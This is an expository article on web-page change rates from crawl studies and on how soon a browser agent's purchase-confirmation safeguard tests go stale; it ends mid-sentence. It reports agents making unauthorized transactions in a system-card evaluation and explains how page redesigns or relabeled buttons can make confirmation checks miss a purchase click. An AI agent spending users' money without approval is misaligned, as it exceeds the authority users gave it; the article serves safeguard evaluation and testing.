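# How Fast Websites Change and How Often a Browser Agent's Safeguards Need Retesting

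## What it means for a safeguard test to go out of date

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing and submitting forms. People use these agents to order groceries, book tables and manage email, so the agents can spend money, send messages and delete things. Developers therefore add safeguards meant to stop or check harmful or irreversible actions, and they usually test these before release. Each test covers the agent only on particular web pages at a particular time. Websites change, so the result becomes less reliable as it ages, even if nobody changes the agent.

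### The checkout page

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early browser agent called Operator, describes nearly the same task, in which the agent searches for shoes, goes to the retailer's checkout page and completes the purchase. Searching for the wrong shoes does no harm, but clicking "Place order" spends the user's money. That click is the consequential step, meaning the point where an action has effects that are hard to undo. The safeguard is a rule that the agent must ask the user before it makes that click.

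Developers build such checks in several ways. The prompt in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tells the agent to verify the contents of the cart before it clicks a "Proceed to checkout", "Place order" or "Pay" button, "(or equivalent)". OpenAI trains its models to follow a written confirmation policy, supplied in the standing instructions that come before the user's request. In *WebGuard*, a dataset for training separate checking models, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) have a second model rate each proposed action as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and the agent pauses when the rating passes a threshold the user has chosen. In Google's Chrome browser, according to Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, triggers a confirmation automatically, while for purchases the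 agent "will try to pause" based on a model's judgment. Apart from the fixed list, all of these checks depend on a model recognizing the consequential step on a page, and the shop can change how that step looks.

A safeguard evaluation presents the agent with many such steps and usually measures recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asked for it. OpenAI reported an average recall of 92% for Operator across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Later scores for purchases alone are close to perfect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists 100% for financial transactions and 91.0% overall, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.94 for confirmations in general.

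OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a harder test, in which evaluators placed agents in realistic workplace applications and gave them deliberately ambiguous instructions. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an unauthorized-transaction rate of 38.0% without the confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. The policy made a large difference, at least for Sol, so it matters how long such a result remains valid.

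Suppose a tester runs the shoe errand twenty times at one shop on September 1, and the agent asks before the click every time. That result applies to one version of the agent, one safeguard and the checkout page as it was that day. Developers already retest when the agent changes. When OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator, it reran the confirmation evaluation from the previous version. Developers give less attention to changes in the page, partly because they do much of this testing away from live shops, where a failed safeguard would mean a real order. Operator's outside testers built mock websites for some of their attacks. Parker describes automated attacks on Chrome's agent that use generated, sandboxed sites, and OpenAI says its system-card evaluations run offline unless it specifies otherwise.

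The same test on a frozen copy of a shop's website should give about the same score next year, but the copy will resemble the real shop less as the shop changes.

### Content, markup and structure

Three things on a website can change, and they matter to the checkout test in different degrees.

A content change alters the text or data that a page shows. For example, the shop cuts the price of the shoes from $90 to $75. The button, its label and the steps leading to it stay the same, so this change could not plausibly affect whether the agent asks first, unless the safeguard applies only above some price.

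A markup change alters a page's HTML, the code that describes its elements, their attributes and how they nest. The browser uses this code to build a tree of elements called the DOM, and many agents and safeguards read that tree, or a simplified version of it, instead of the picture on the screen. If the shop's developers replace the standard button element with a generic box styled to look identical, a human shopper won't notice. A safeguard that works from screenshots will probably give the same result as before, but one that looks for button elements in the DOM could miss the click.

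Site structure means which pages a site has, how they link and the order of steps in its workflows. The shop adds a "Buy now" button to the product page that charges a stored card at once. The old checkout still exists, but the agent can now also make a purchase on a page where clicking used to be harmless. Of the three changes, this one is most likely to turn a pass into a failure, because an agent that expects to be asked for its decision at the checkout may buy the item without ever reaching it.

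The categories are only a rough guide to which changes matter. Relabeling the shop's button from "Place order" to "Continue" is a small content change by the definition above, but it could matter more than a complete rewrite of the page's HTML. A new color scheme may fall into none of the three categories and still alter what a screenshot-reading agent sees.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) draws a similar distinction in a controlled test of how agents cope with a changing web. It uses three imitation websites, one of them a shop, in six versions each. The versions differ in visual design, front-end code and workflow, but the data and tasks stay the same. Ishmam and Marino built imitations because the live web changes slowly, unpredictably and outside researchers' control, which makes it impossible to study the effects on agents systematically. Measured rates of change on real sites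 are also limited because they usually combine content changes, such as a price cut, with interface changes, such as a new "Buy now" button.

### Hazard rate and half-life

To compare measurements that cover different periods, it helps to convert them into one quantity. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that something still valid stops being valid. If λ stays constant, then in every short stretch of time the same fraction of the surviving items drops out, and the share that survives to time $t$ is

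$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The half-life is the time after which half of the set has changed or become invalid. Setting $S(t)$ to one half gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.693}{\lambda}.$$

In practice, we calculate the decay rate $\lambda$ from an observed loss. If a share $p$ of the items is gone after a time $t$, then $\lambda = -\ln(1-p)/t$.

If a tester saves 100 checkout pages in January and 20 of them have changed in a way the tester cares about by July, then λ = −ln(0.8)/6 = 0.223/6, or about 0.037 a month, and the half-life is 0.693/0.037, or about 19 months. Simple proportion would give 15 months (20% in six months, so 50% in fifteen). That is too short because each six-month loss is a fifth of the pages still unchanged, which leaves 80 pages after six months, 64 after twelve, and about 51 after eighteen.

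The conversion works for any period of observation, so long as the half-life comes out in the same unit:

| Share lost in one period | λ per period | Half-life, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.357 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.609 | 0.43 |

A set that loses 5% in a week has a half-life of 13.5 weeks, and a set that loses 5% in a year has a half-life of 13.5 years.

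### When one rate is a poor description

All of this depends on λ being constant, which is a strong assumption for websites. It implies that a checkout page unchanged for three years is as likely to change next month as one the shop rebuilds every few weeks. Real collections of pages include both kinds.

The mixture can distort a half-life badly. Suppose again that there are 100 checkouts, but 15 belong to shops that experiment constantly, with λ = 0.5 a month, and the other 85 have λ = 0.01. After six months about 81 are unchanged, almost the same as in the earlier case, which gives a half-life of between 19 and 20 months. But nearly all of the 15 fast-changing pages have changed by then, and the rest change slowly, so it takes about 53 months for half the set to change. A tester who had watched for only one month would have seen a loss of just under 7% and computed a half-life of about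 10 months.

The same 100 pages give a half-life of 10, 19 or 53 months, depending on the length of the study and its assumptions. A half-life from a short study tends to be too short when extrapolated over years. It also describes neither group of shops, since the half-life is about six weeks for shops that change often and nearly six years for those that rarely change.

Redesigns break the assumption in another way. A shop may leave its checkout alone for two years and then replace it overnight. The hazard is close to zero on most days and very high on one, so the average doesn't describe any actual day. Shops that use the same e-commerce platform's checkout would also change together when the platform ships a new version, so a set of 100 shops on three platforms would behave more like a set of three.

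λ is still a fair summary when the items are alike and change independently, and it puts different studies on one scale. But anyone reporting it needs to state the period of observation and should preferably give a separate value for each kind of site.

### One shop's result and a whole evaluation

The evaluation half-life is the time after which a safeguard test result has a 50% chance of no longer holding. It differs greatly from one result to another.

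For the single shop, the claim is that the agent asks before it clicks on this page. If λ for that claim is 0.037 a month, the half-life is 19 months, as in the worked case. If the tester instead covers 50 shops, each with the same λ and each changing independently, the claim becomes that the agent asks at every one of them. A single failure makes this false, so the hazards add up to about 1.86 a month, and the half-life drops to roughly eleven days.

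Most published scores are instead averages, such as "the agent asks in 92% of cases." An average can stay accurate after most of the pages behind it have changed. If half of the 50 shops have changed after 19 months, but the new pages are about as hard for the safeguard overall as the old ones, a fresh run should again score near 92%, though the old results no longer show which shops pass. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a judge checks agents' claims against the live web pages they cite, reports a somewhat similar pattern. Comparisons between agents stayed largely stable across repeated evaluations, while on individual tasks 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) stayed the same.

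An average result, however, can't reassure someone who uses only one shop. The average also depends on the new pages resembling the old ones, and safeguards perform differently from site to site. Zheng and colleagues collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites and trained checking models on part of them, but the models still performed worse on sites from domains missing from the training data. The researchers also note that a recall of 95% lets through one risky action in twenty. If a new kind of checkout spreads across many shops at once, it could change both the average and the results for individual shops.

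### Why the evidence is indirect

Researchers could measure an evaluation's half-life directly by repeating the same evaluation every month or so with one unchanged agent, one safeguard and one list of live sites. No published study appears to have done this. The available half-lives for safeguard tests are therefore inferred from proxies, some of which are closer than others to what such a study would measure.

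Web crawls are the least direct evidence of whether a safeguard test is out of date. A crawler fetches the same pages repeatedly and compares the copies. This gives large samples and clear rates of change, but it counts a new headline and a rebuilt checkout page equally as changes.

Extraction rules are a somewhat closer comparison. An extraction rule, or wrapper, is a stored path or pattern that locates one piece of data in a page's markup, such as the price of the shoes. It stops working when the markup around that data changes, so its lifetime gives some indication of how often pages change in ways that break software. An agent that reads the words on a button may still handle many of those changes.

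Benchmarks that run on live public websites provide a record of task attrition, the loss of tasks because a site, its data or access to it has changed. *WebVoyager*, one of the best known, began with 643 tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses 536 of them, leaving out outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the network used for testing. Unlike crawls, attrition reflects how agents actually use sites, but it has several causes. Among 100 live-site tasks in *WebFovea* (2026), 13 had reference answers that no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the test network. Attrition also depends on human judgment. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) criticizes evaluators for dropping difficult tasks as impossible. Attrition can also miss redesigns, because *PersonaTrail* (2026) notes that a changed interface does not necessarily make a task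 infeasible. It is even less useful for judging safeguards, because an agent may still be able to buy the shoes on a changed page but no longer ask first.

Experiments that hold the agent fixed are the closest in design to a measurement of how safeguard tests go out of date. Ishmam and Marino vary the website and keep the tasks the same. *EverydayBench* rejudges a fixed set of agent outputs after 20 and 30 days, so any change in the score comes from the web. Both measure how well agents do their tasks. Applying their results to the checkout still requires an estimate of how many of the changes that affect an agent's success would also affect whether it stops to ask before "Place order".

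## Daily and weekly crawls: pages changed, pages gone, links replaced

Search engines answer queries from stored copies of web pages, which become outdated as the pages change. To work out how often to fetch a page again, researchers around 2000 began downloading the same pages repeatedly and counting how many had changed. The half-lives calculated from these crawls range from eleven days to about fifteen years. Some of that spread comes from real differences between pages, but much of it depends on what each team counted as a change.

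### Any change at all

Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina published a widely cited crawl in 2000. Their crawler visited 720,000 pages on 270 popular web servers every day for four months, taking at most 3,000 pages from any one server. They recorded an MD5 checksum at each visit, which is a short code computed from every byte of the page, including the HTML. Changing a single character changes the checksum, so comparing checksums shows whether a page changed but not by how much.

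*A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues, 2003) summarizes a four-month study in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and half had changed after about 50 days. It took 11 days for half the .com pages to change and the full four months for half the .gov pages.

The two overall figures can't come from one constant rate of change. If 40% of pages change in a week, λ is 0.511 a week and half the pages should change within nine and a half days. But half the pages took 50 days to change, so roughly 40% changed in the first week and only another 10% in the six weeks after it. A few shops that change their pages often, among many that rarely do, would produce the same pattern.

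This is clearer in the .com pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina reported that over 40% of them changed every day. Fetterly and colleagues' summary is not a reliable source for this figure, since it gives 23% in one place and almost 25% in another. If the unchanged pages kept changing at a constant 40% a day, only 36% would remain unchanged after two days. But half of them lasted 11 days, so a .com page of that time tended either to change almost at once or to stay the same for a good while.

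Other samples gave slower rates. Kim and colleagues crawled about 1.8 million addresses on 34,000 Korean sites every two days for 100 days in early 2004, according to the course notes in Princeton's *Characteristics of change for Web pages*. About 64% of pages on well-known sites and 66% of pages on randomly chosen sites did not change in that time. At that rate, half the pages would change in a little over five months, about three times as long as Cho and Garcia-Molina's 50 days. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the well-known and random Korean sites had nearly the same rates. The two studies also differed in country, year and mix of pages.

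### What a checksum counts and what text overlap counts

Fetterly and colleagues studied how much pages changed as well as how often. In late November 2002 they started a crawler that followed links from Yahoo's home page until it had downloaded 151 million HTML pages. They then tried to fetch each page ten more times, about once a week, until February 2003. For each download they recorded a checksum, as Cho and Garcia-Molina had, and a measure of the words on the page.

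To get the word measure, their software first replaced all HTML markup with blank space. It then treated the remaining text as a set of overlapping five-word sequences, called shingles. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of shingles in two versions of a page, their similarity is the number of shingles in both divided by the number in either:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two identical texts score 1, and two texts that share no five-word run, or shingle, score 0. The software kept only 84 shingles per page, chosen by 84 fixed random functions so that each one matches its counterpart in the other version with a probability equal to the similarity. The number of matches out of 84 therefore estimates how much text survived.

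Of all pairs of successive downloads, 65.2% had identical checksums. Another 9.2% had different checksums but matched on all 84 shingles, which suggests that only the markup had changed. In the remaining quarter, the words had changed, usually very little. Fetterly and colleagues classed the change as large or complete in only about 3% of pairs, where at most 28 of the 84 shingles still matched.

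One set of downloads can therefore give very different half-lives, depending on the definition:

| What counts as a change | Share of weekly pairs that changed | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any byte of the page | 34.8% | 11 days |
| Any detectable change in the text, markup ignored | 25.6% | 16 days |
| Loss of two-thirds or more of the text | about 3% | 23 weeks |

The half-lives in the right-hand column are too short for the whole set because the pages change at different rates. Fetterly and colleagues found that a page's past changes predict its future changes very well. The rows can still usefully be compared, because the half-lives in all of them are too short for the same reason.

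The same page can have very different half-lives depending on how change is measured. Suppose the shop's checkout shows the current date and a small rotating advertisement. Its checksum changes every day, which gives a half-life of less than a day. But nearly all its text may stay the same for a year, so a measure that ignores small edits gives a half-life of a year or more. Some pages even change between two consecutive visits. Fetterly and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and others, who fetched 100,000 pages twice in immediate succession and compared the sizes of each page and its embedded images. The sizes differed for 40% of the pages.

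Neither measure picks out the changes that matter to a safeguard. If a page has $n$ words and one word changes to another that appears nowhere else on the page, then with shingles of $k$ words the similarity between the versions is

$$\frac{n-k}{n+k}.$$

If the shop's checkout has 200 words and the developers relabel the "Pay" button "Continue", the similarity with five-word shingles is 195/205, or 95%. A search engine could ignore that change, but it might affect a safeguard. If the developers rewrite the button's HTML and keep the label, the similarity is 100%. That edit falls in the 9.2% of pairs where the markup changed but the words didn't, along with every change to a link address or an image file.

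Like Cho and Garcia-Molina, Fetterly and colleagues found that .com pages changed more often than .gov or .edu pages. They also found, contrary to their expectations, that pages of 32 kilobytes and over changed much more often than pages of 4 kilobytes and under. This effect was strongest in .com and .net.

In a typical week, 27% of pages in .de went through a large or complete change, against 3% for the web as a whole. The researchers read a few of the German pages and found machine-generated pornographic text, which a server reassembled on each visit to attract search engines. One such server accounted for more than a million addresses on over 116,000 host names, and for more than 15% of all the .de pages in the sample. Excluding this and similar servers removed about 60% of the excess. One operator's software had shifted the measured rate for a whole country, which is a good reason to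 look at the pages behind any crawl's average before trusting it.

### A year of weekly visits to 154 sites

A crawl that works from a fixed list of addresses can track how pages change and disappear, but it misses new ones. To include new pages, Ntoulas, Cho and Olston (2004), in *What's New on the Web?*, crawled each site afresh from its home page every week from October 2002 to October 2003. They chose 154 popular sites from the top of the topic categories in Google's web directory and collected up to 200,000 pages from each, for an average of 4.4 million pages a week.

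In that average week, 8% of the pages had addresses not found in earlier crawls. The total number of pages stayed roughly level, so old ones must have been disappearing about as fast. After four weeks, about 75% of the original pages were still there. New pages had replaced half of them after about nine months, and just over 40% remained at the end of the year.

These numbers again rule out a uniform risk. If every page had faced an 8% chance of disappearing each week, only about 1.4% would have survived 51 weeks. Most of the turnover must have been among pages that had appeared recently, while many older pages remained. Ntoulas and colleagues noticed that the number of new pages jumped about once a month, usually near the end of a calendar month. The additions included job advertisements and entry pages to archives. The researchers also tried to fit the disappearance of pages with linear,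 exponential and inverse-polynomial curves. None fitted well, but the straight line came closest, with an R-squared of 0.8, ahead of the exponential curve that a constant λ implies.

A page can also disappear while its text remains elsewhere on the site. Ntoulas and colleagues divided all the text into 50-word shingles and found that only 5% of the shingles in a typical week were new, compared with 8% of the pages. After a year, more than half of the original shingles were still somewhere on the sites. New pages seem to borrow heavily from old ones, and some pages that appear to be gone have probably moved to a new address. A test script that opens a stored address would not find a checkout page that had moved, but an agent that starts at the shop's home page and follows links might still reach it.

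Links changed faster than either pages or text. Each week about 25% of the links were new, and after a year only 24% of the original ones remained, which gives a half-life of just under six months. Links are the crawls' closest measure of site structure, since they determine which pages an agent can reach and in what order. But most links on a popular site aren't part of the purchase process. A shop that rotates its "customers also bought" panel every day replaces dozens of links without changing the path from cart to payment. So a checkout's workflow probably has a half-life longer than six months, although the crawls didn't measure that path separately.

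### How often a page changes and how much of it lasts

Of the pages that survived the whole year, about half never changed, and about 15% changed between every pair of weekly visits. Most of the rest changed either rarely or almost every week.

Ntoulas and colleagues measured the size of each change with a distance that search engines use to compare documents. It is based on word counts, with more weight given to rare words, and runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). The distance was below 0.05 in 65% of all changes. They attributed these small changes to advertisements, counters and "last updated" lines. When they checked some frequently changing pages by hand, they found the same things, along with weather and stock prices.

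In these data, how often a page changed was a poor guide to how much of it a tester would still recognize. Pages that changed every week differed by about 17% from one week to the next, but after 50 weeks they differed by only about 30% from their first version, because the same part of the page kept changing. Pages that changed between 30 and 40 times in the year differed by only 5% to 10% each time but ended up more than 50% different from their first version, because each edit tended to change a different part. A tester who ranked the shop's pages by how often they changed would retest the page with the rotating offers before the slowly rewritten one, although more of the rewritten page's original content is gone.

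How much a page had changed in the past was a better predictor of how much it would change later. From one three-month period to the next, the amount of change differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 80% of pages. Pages on Columbia University's website were more predictable than those of the entertainment magazine E! Online, where many pages began changing faster or slower from one week to the next.

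Christopher Olston and Sandeep Pandey studied the same question in 2008 using a measure they called information longevity. According to the Princeton course notes, they downloaded 10,000 random addresses from Yahoo's collection every two days, for 50 snapshots over about 100 days in 2006, and also took 30 snapshots of 10,000 pages from a curated directory. A page's change frequency was the number of snapshots that differed from the one before. Its information longevity was the average number of consecutive snapshots in which a shingle stayed on the page. A blog post stays up much longer than a quotation of the day, even if both are on pages that change daily.

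How often a page changes is only loosely related to how long its content lasts. The course notes call frequency and longevity "not strongly correlated", while *Look back, look around* (2021), a study of how to predict new links, reports no correlation. A page that changes often may therefore still hold most of what a tester saw. Longevity was proposed as a way for crawlers to prioritize pages whose content persists. Someone maintaining a safeguard test has nearly the opposite interest, because they need to catch rare but important changes to the persistent part of the page, which includes the button and the wording around it. An average lifetime over all the shingles on the page mostly reflects other text.

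### Do changes arrive at a constant rate?

The half-life formula uses a constant hazard rate, which amounts to assuming that changes to a page form a Poisson process. In such a process, changes occur independently at a fixed average rate, and the times between them follow an exponential distribution. The model is convenient because the rates of independent pages add up, as they did for the 50 shops.

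The mixed rates in the crawls above are compatible with the Poisson model, since each page could still change as a Poisson process with its own rate. Testing this requires measuring the gaps between changes on individual pages.

*Microscale Evolution of Web Pages* (Grimes and O'Brien, 2008) reports an hourly crawl of 29,000 fast-changing pages at Google. The pages came from a feed of over a billion documents and changed on average at least once every 48 hours. Grimes and O'Brien compared versions by a fingerprint that stays similar when the content is similar, and counted a change only when at least 6 bits differed. Pages that changed about once a day had far more gaps of exactly 24 hours than a Poisson process, with its exponentially distributed gaps, would produce. Nearly 20% of the pages fitted a regular hourly pattern better than a Poisson process. In groups of European and East Asian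 pages, updates fell off at night and more so at weekends. Grimes and O'Brien called the evidence on the Poisson model "somewhat inconclusive", since few pages were strictly consistent with it but only a small portion departed from it significantly.

There is less evidence for the Poisson model than its popularity suggests. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) supports it with earlier experiments and the complete history of only one page, from April to August 2020, whose gaps between changes closely matched an exponential distribution. The survey *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) includes crawl schedules that assume independent Poisson changes, and *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still uses the same model. The model is a reasonable choice for a search engine, because a crawl schedule can work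 well even if the model is only roughly right.

For a safeguard test the regular patterns could matter more. If a shop updates its website every second Tuesday, a test run on the Wednesday after a release stays current for almost two weeks, while a test run on the Monday before the next release stays current for a day. Under a Poisson process, the expected wait until the next change would be the same on both days. Grimes and O'Brien tested only pages that change every day or two, so their results are little evidence about a checkout page that changes twice a year. A short study of such pages would record too few gaps between changes to test for a pattern.

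Weekly crawling also introduces error, because it can detect that a page changed but not whether it changed once or six times since the last visit. Counting the detected changes therefore overstates the time between changes on pages that change often. Statistical corrections for this also assume a Poisson process.

### Vanished pages since 2013

No crawl published between 2020 and 2026 appears to repeat the early studies, which fetched a fixed set of public pages at short intervals and measured how many had changed. The half-lives for changed content therefore describe the web of about 1999 to 2008. Newer estimates could draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and archives billions at a time. But Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, observes that researchers have rarely used it to study how the web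 evolves. He gives cost as one obvious reason, since a single compressed archive grew from about 50 terabytes in 2019 to 100 in 2023. He reduces the cost by adding the last-modified date that each server reports for a page to the index, which is much smaller than the archive. He also finds signs that web pages are shifting from human authoring to automatic generation, which is another reason not to apply rates from 2003 to today's web.

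The recent studies do measure how many pages are gone. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2024, *When Online Content Disappears*) sampled about 90,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open all of them in October 2023. They counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine definite error codes or gave no valid response. A quarter of the pages were gone, and in about two-thirds of those cases the site itself still worked.

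Most of the samples came from crawls in March or April, so the ages below are approximate, and the half-lives follow from them on the assumption of a constant rate:

| Year of the sample | Approximate age in October 2023 | Share gone | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 months | 8% | 4 years |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 6 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 8 years |
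| 2017 | 6.5 years | 26% | 15 years |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 15 years |

The implied half-life nearly quadruples as the samples get older. A likely cause is again a mixture of short-lived and durable pages. More of the 2019 pages had disappeared than of the 2017 pages, so the samples also differ from year to year. Ntoulas and colleagues found a much shorter half-life of nine months, and they guessed that only 20% of web pages would survive a year. By comparison with these results, that guess looks far too low, at least for pages that Common Crawl picks up. They reached it by multiplying their own 40% survival rate by a separate estimate that half of all websites go offline each year.

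Researchers at Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive looked back at archived pages instead. Their sample, described in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025), contains 27.3 million addresses that the archive first captured between 1996 and 2021, with 3.8 billion stored copies. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group, 2024) reports that 35.3% of those addresses still led to a working page in 2023. Home pages had a half-life of about nine years, while deep links (addresses with a path after the site name) had a half-life of about one year.

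The two half-lives are less precise than they look. The group calculated them only on pages that had died by 2023, which leaves out the survivors and makes the half-lives too short. The effect is stronger for pages that appeared late in the sample, because a page first captured in 2018 could enter the calculation only if it died within about five years. This probably explains some of the drop in median lifespan among newer home pages, to 2.6 years. In a poster from the same project, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) give half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and six months to three years for those from 2003 to 2021, and those figures need the same caution. The archive also rarely visits pages on a regular schedule, so the group often knew only that a page had died between two captures, not exactly when.

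Still, home pages probably do last longer than deep links, since both estimates were calculated the same way. The shop where the agent buys running shoes will most likely have the same home page address in five years, while the address of a particular pair may be gone by next season. A test that begins at the home page and searches for the shoes will therefore keep working longer than one that opens the product page directly, whatever happens to the safeguard.

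Redirects make it harder to count lost pages. In June 2023 about 40% of the addresses in the sample redirected the crawler. Many of these redirects were trivial, such as a move from http to https, but others led from a missing page to the site's home page, an online pharmacy or a login screen. The study counts an address as alive if the redirect ends at any working page. Fetterly and colleagues found 88% of addresses still available after ten weeks, but they didn't follow redirects, so they counted moved pages as lost.

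Links in published articles similarly stop working over longer periods. In 2021, Jonathan Zittrain and his team analyzed about 2 million outside links in *New York Times* articles, according to Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026). A quarter of the links to specific pages no longer worked, including 72% of those from 1998.

All of these studies count pages that disappeared and leave out pages whose contents changed at the same address. The Old Dominion group says it is analyzing how far the surviving pages have drifted from their first archived versions, but it hasn't reported results. Until it does, the half-lives in these studies are best read as upper limits on how long pages stay unchanged, because a checkout page that still loads may have changed completely.

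### The pages crawlers don't reach

The main weakness of this evidence for deciding how often to retest safeguards is that it omits the page where the agent spends money. A crawler follows links but doesn't sign in, put shoes in a cart or type a delivery address, so it never sees the pages that a site shows only after those steps. Ntoulas and colleagues downloaded what their crawler could reach by following links from each site's home page. Fetterly and colleagues downloaded only pages served over plain HTTP, not HTTPS, the encrypted version that shops use to take payment details. This would have excluded almost any real checkout of the time, even one that a page linked to directly.

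During Fetterly and colleagues' ten-week study, some servers that had allowed the crawler's first visit later began to exclude it, apparently in reaction to the crawl. An agent working in a user's browser reaches a different part of the web, and so did one hourly crawl that chose its pages by what people visit.

The method also doesn't suit checkout pages very well. Each shopper sees their own items, address and stored card, so two downloads would nearly always differ, and a checksum would record a change even when the shop itself had not changed. To measure how often the checkout changes, a researcher would have to add the same item to the cart from the same account on every visit, then compare the steps and buttons, ignoring prices.

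Whether checkouts change faster or slower than public pages is an open question. Checkouts might change less because they carry no news and few advertisements, which account for many of the changes in the crawls. But shops have a strong reason to experiment with the page where customers decide whether to pay, so checkouts might change more, and in the parts that a safeguard depends on. The .com figures can't answer this because they mix shop pages with every other kind of commercial page and include no pages behind a login.

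## An hourly crawl of pages people visit

For *The Web Changes Everything* (2009), Adar, Teevan and colleagues fetched 54,788 pages every hour for five weeks in 2007. They chose the pages from records of what people had visited. A crawler that follows links collects many pages that hardly anyone opens, so their sample is closer to the pages where someone might use a browser agent.

The records covered 612,000 people. *Large Scale Analysis of Web Revisitation Patterns* (Adar, Teevan and Dumais, 2008) had already analyzed five weeks of their browsing to learn how and why people return to pages. For the crawl, the researchers sampled pages by popularity (how many people visited a page) and by revisits (how often the same people returned). A random draw from all the addresses would probably have produced mostly pages with few visitors. The averages below therefore describe a deliberately varied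 sample, which differs from both the web as a whole and what people look at in a typical hour.

Choosing pages from people's browsing logs doesn't solve the problem of checkouts either, because a crawler that requests a logged payment page still has no cart or account.

### How often the pages changed

Over the five weeks, 34% of the pages never changed. The others changed every 123 hours on average, or about every five days. In the Korean crawl in the previous section, by contrast, about two-thirds of pages were unchanged after 100 days. Adar and colleagues concluded that their pages changed faster than the randomly sampled pages in earlier work.

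One likely reason is that people return to pages that get updated. In *Resonance on the Web*, Adar, Teevan and Dumais (2009) compared an hourly crawl of more than 40,000 pages with the visits of 2.3 million people, and found that return visits were related to how much a page changed and what kind of change it was. The hourly schedule may also contribute, since frequent checks give a crawler more chances to catch a page in a different state.

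The two headline figures imply very different half-lives. Assuming a constant rate of change, 34% of pages unchanged after five weeks implies a half-life of 22 days, while an average of 123 hours between changes implies 3.6 days. At the faster rate, only about one page in a thousand would have stayed the same for the whole crawl. The average is so short partly because it leaves out pages that never changed and partly because a five-week crawl can't record a two-month gap between changes. According to Dumais's lecture slides, *Dynamic Information Environments* (2009), the crawl continued for more than 18 months, long enough to record such gaps.

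The rates depend heavily on the kind of page:

| Kind of page | Mean time between changes | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pages that changed | 123 hours | 3.6 days |
| News | 33 hours | 1.0 days |
| Sport | 66 hours | 1.9 days |
| Industry and trade | 218 hours | 6.3 days |
| .com addresses | 126 hours | 3.6 days |
| .gov addresses | 169 hours | 4.9 days |
| Home pages | 80 hours | 2.3 days |
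| Pages five or more levels deep | 199 hours | 5.7 days |

Change rates vary most by topic, with news pages changing more than six times as often as industry and trade pages. The rates for .com and .gov pages are much closer than in Cho and Garcia-Molina's crawl, perhaps because the government pages people visit are mostly the ones agencies keep up to date.

Depth is the number of levels in the address after the site name. Home pages change often because they carry the latest headlines and offers. Product and checkout pages may change more often than the table suggests for their depth. They usually sit several levels down, where the sample also includes old articles that nobody edits any more, and these would lengthen the average time between changes.

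Santos, Pasini and Freire (2016) found similar differences between topics almost a decade later in *A First Study on Temporal Dynamics of Topics on the Web*. They downloaded pages about Ebola and pages about movies every day for four weeks in December 2015 and January 2016, and compared only the words. About 18% of the Ebola pages and 33% of the movie pages never changed. The movie figure is close to the 34% in the 2007 crawl. Another 29% of the Ebola pages and 25% of the movie pages had changed at every visit. Most pages in both topics changed either nearly every day or hardly at all, much as in the earlier crawls.

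Santos and colleagues also ran a classifier on each day's copy to decide whether the page was still about its topic. Its answer stayed the same throughout for 97.6% of the pages in the Ebola crawl and 92.0% in the movie crawl, although the Ebola pages changed more often. A model that judges whether a click needs confirmation is also a classifier, so it too may give the same answer on many changed pages. The comparison is loose, however, because the meaning of a "Place order" button may depend on just those two words, while a page's topic shows in hundreds.

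### How much of a page changed

To measure the size of a change, Adar and colleagues used the Dice coefficient. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two versions of a page, then

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Two versions with the same words score 1, and two with no word in common score 0. Unlike the five-word shingles in the earlier crawls, this measure ignores word order. Suppose the shop's checkout has 200 different words and the developers relabel the "Pay" button "Continue". If neither word appears elsewhere on the page, the score is 2 × 199/400, or 0.995, compared with 0.95 for shingles. If both words do appear elsewhere, the score is 1 and the measure does not detect the change.

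The kinds of page that change most often tend to change less each time. A news site may replace only one headline an hour on its front page, while a trade association's page may go unedited for weeks before someone rewrites half of it. A tester who used the table's hours between changes to allocate retests would run most of them on news sites, where agents rarely buy anything.

### Two requests at the same moment

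When Adar and colleagues requested the same pages from two machines at the same moment, 11.5% of the pages differed, so some differences between copies of a page don't come from changes over time. Servers can cause these differences by choosing advertisements or featured products at random, or by inserting a different code for each visit.

A half-life that counts all these differences as changes comes out too short. Suppose a tester saves 100 pages, fetches them again a month later and finds that 30 differ. If 11.5% would have differed on an immediate second request, and those differences are unrelated to real edits, the share that actually changed is

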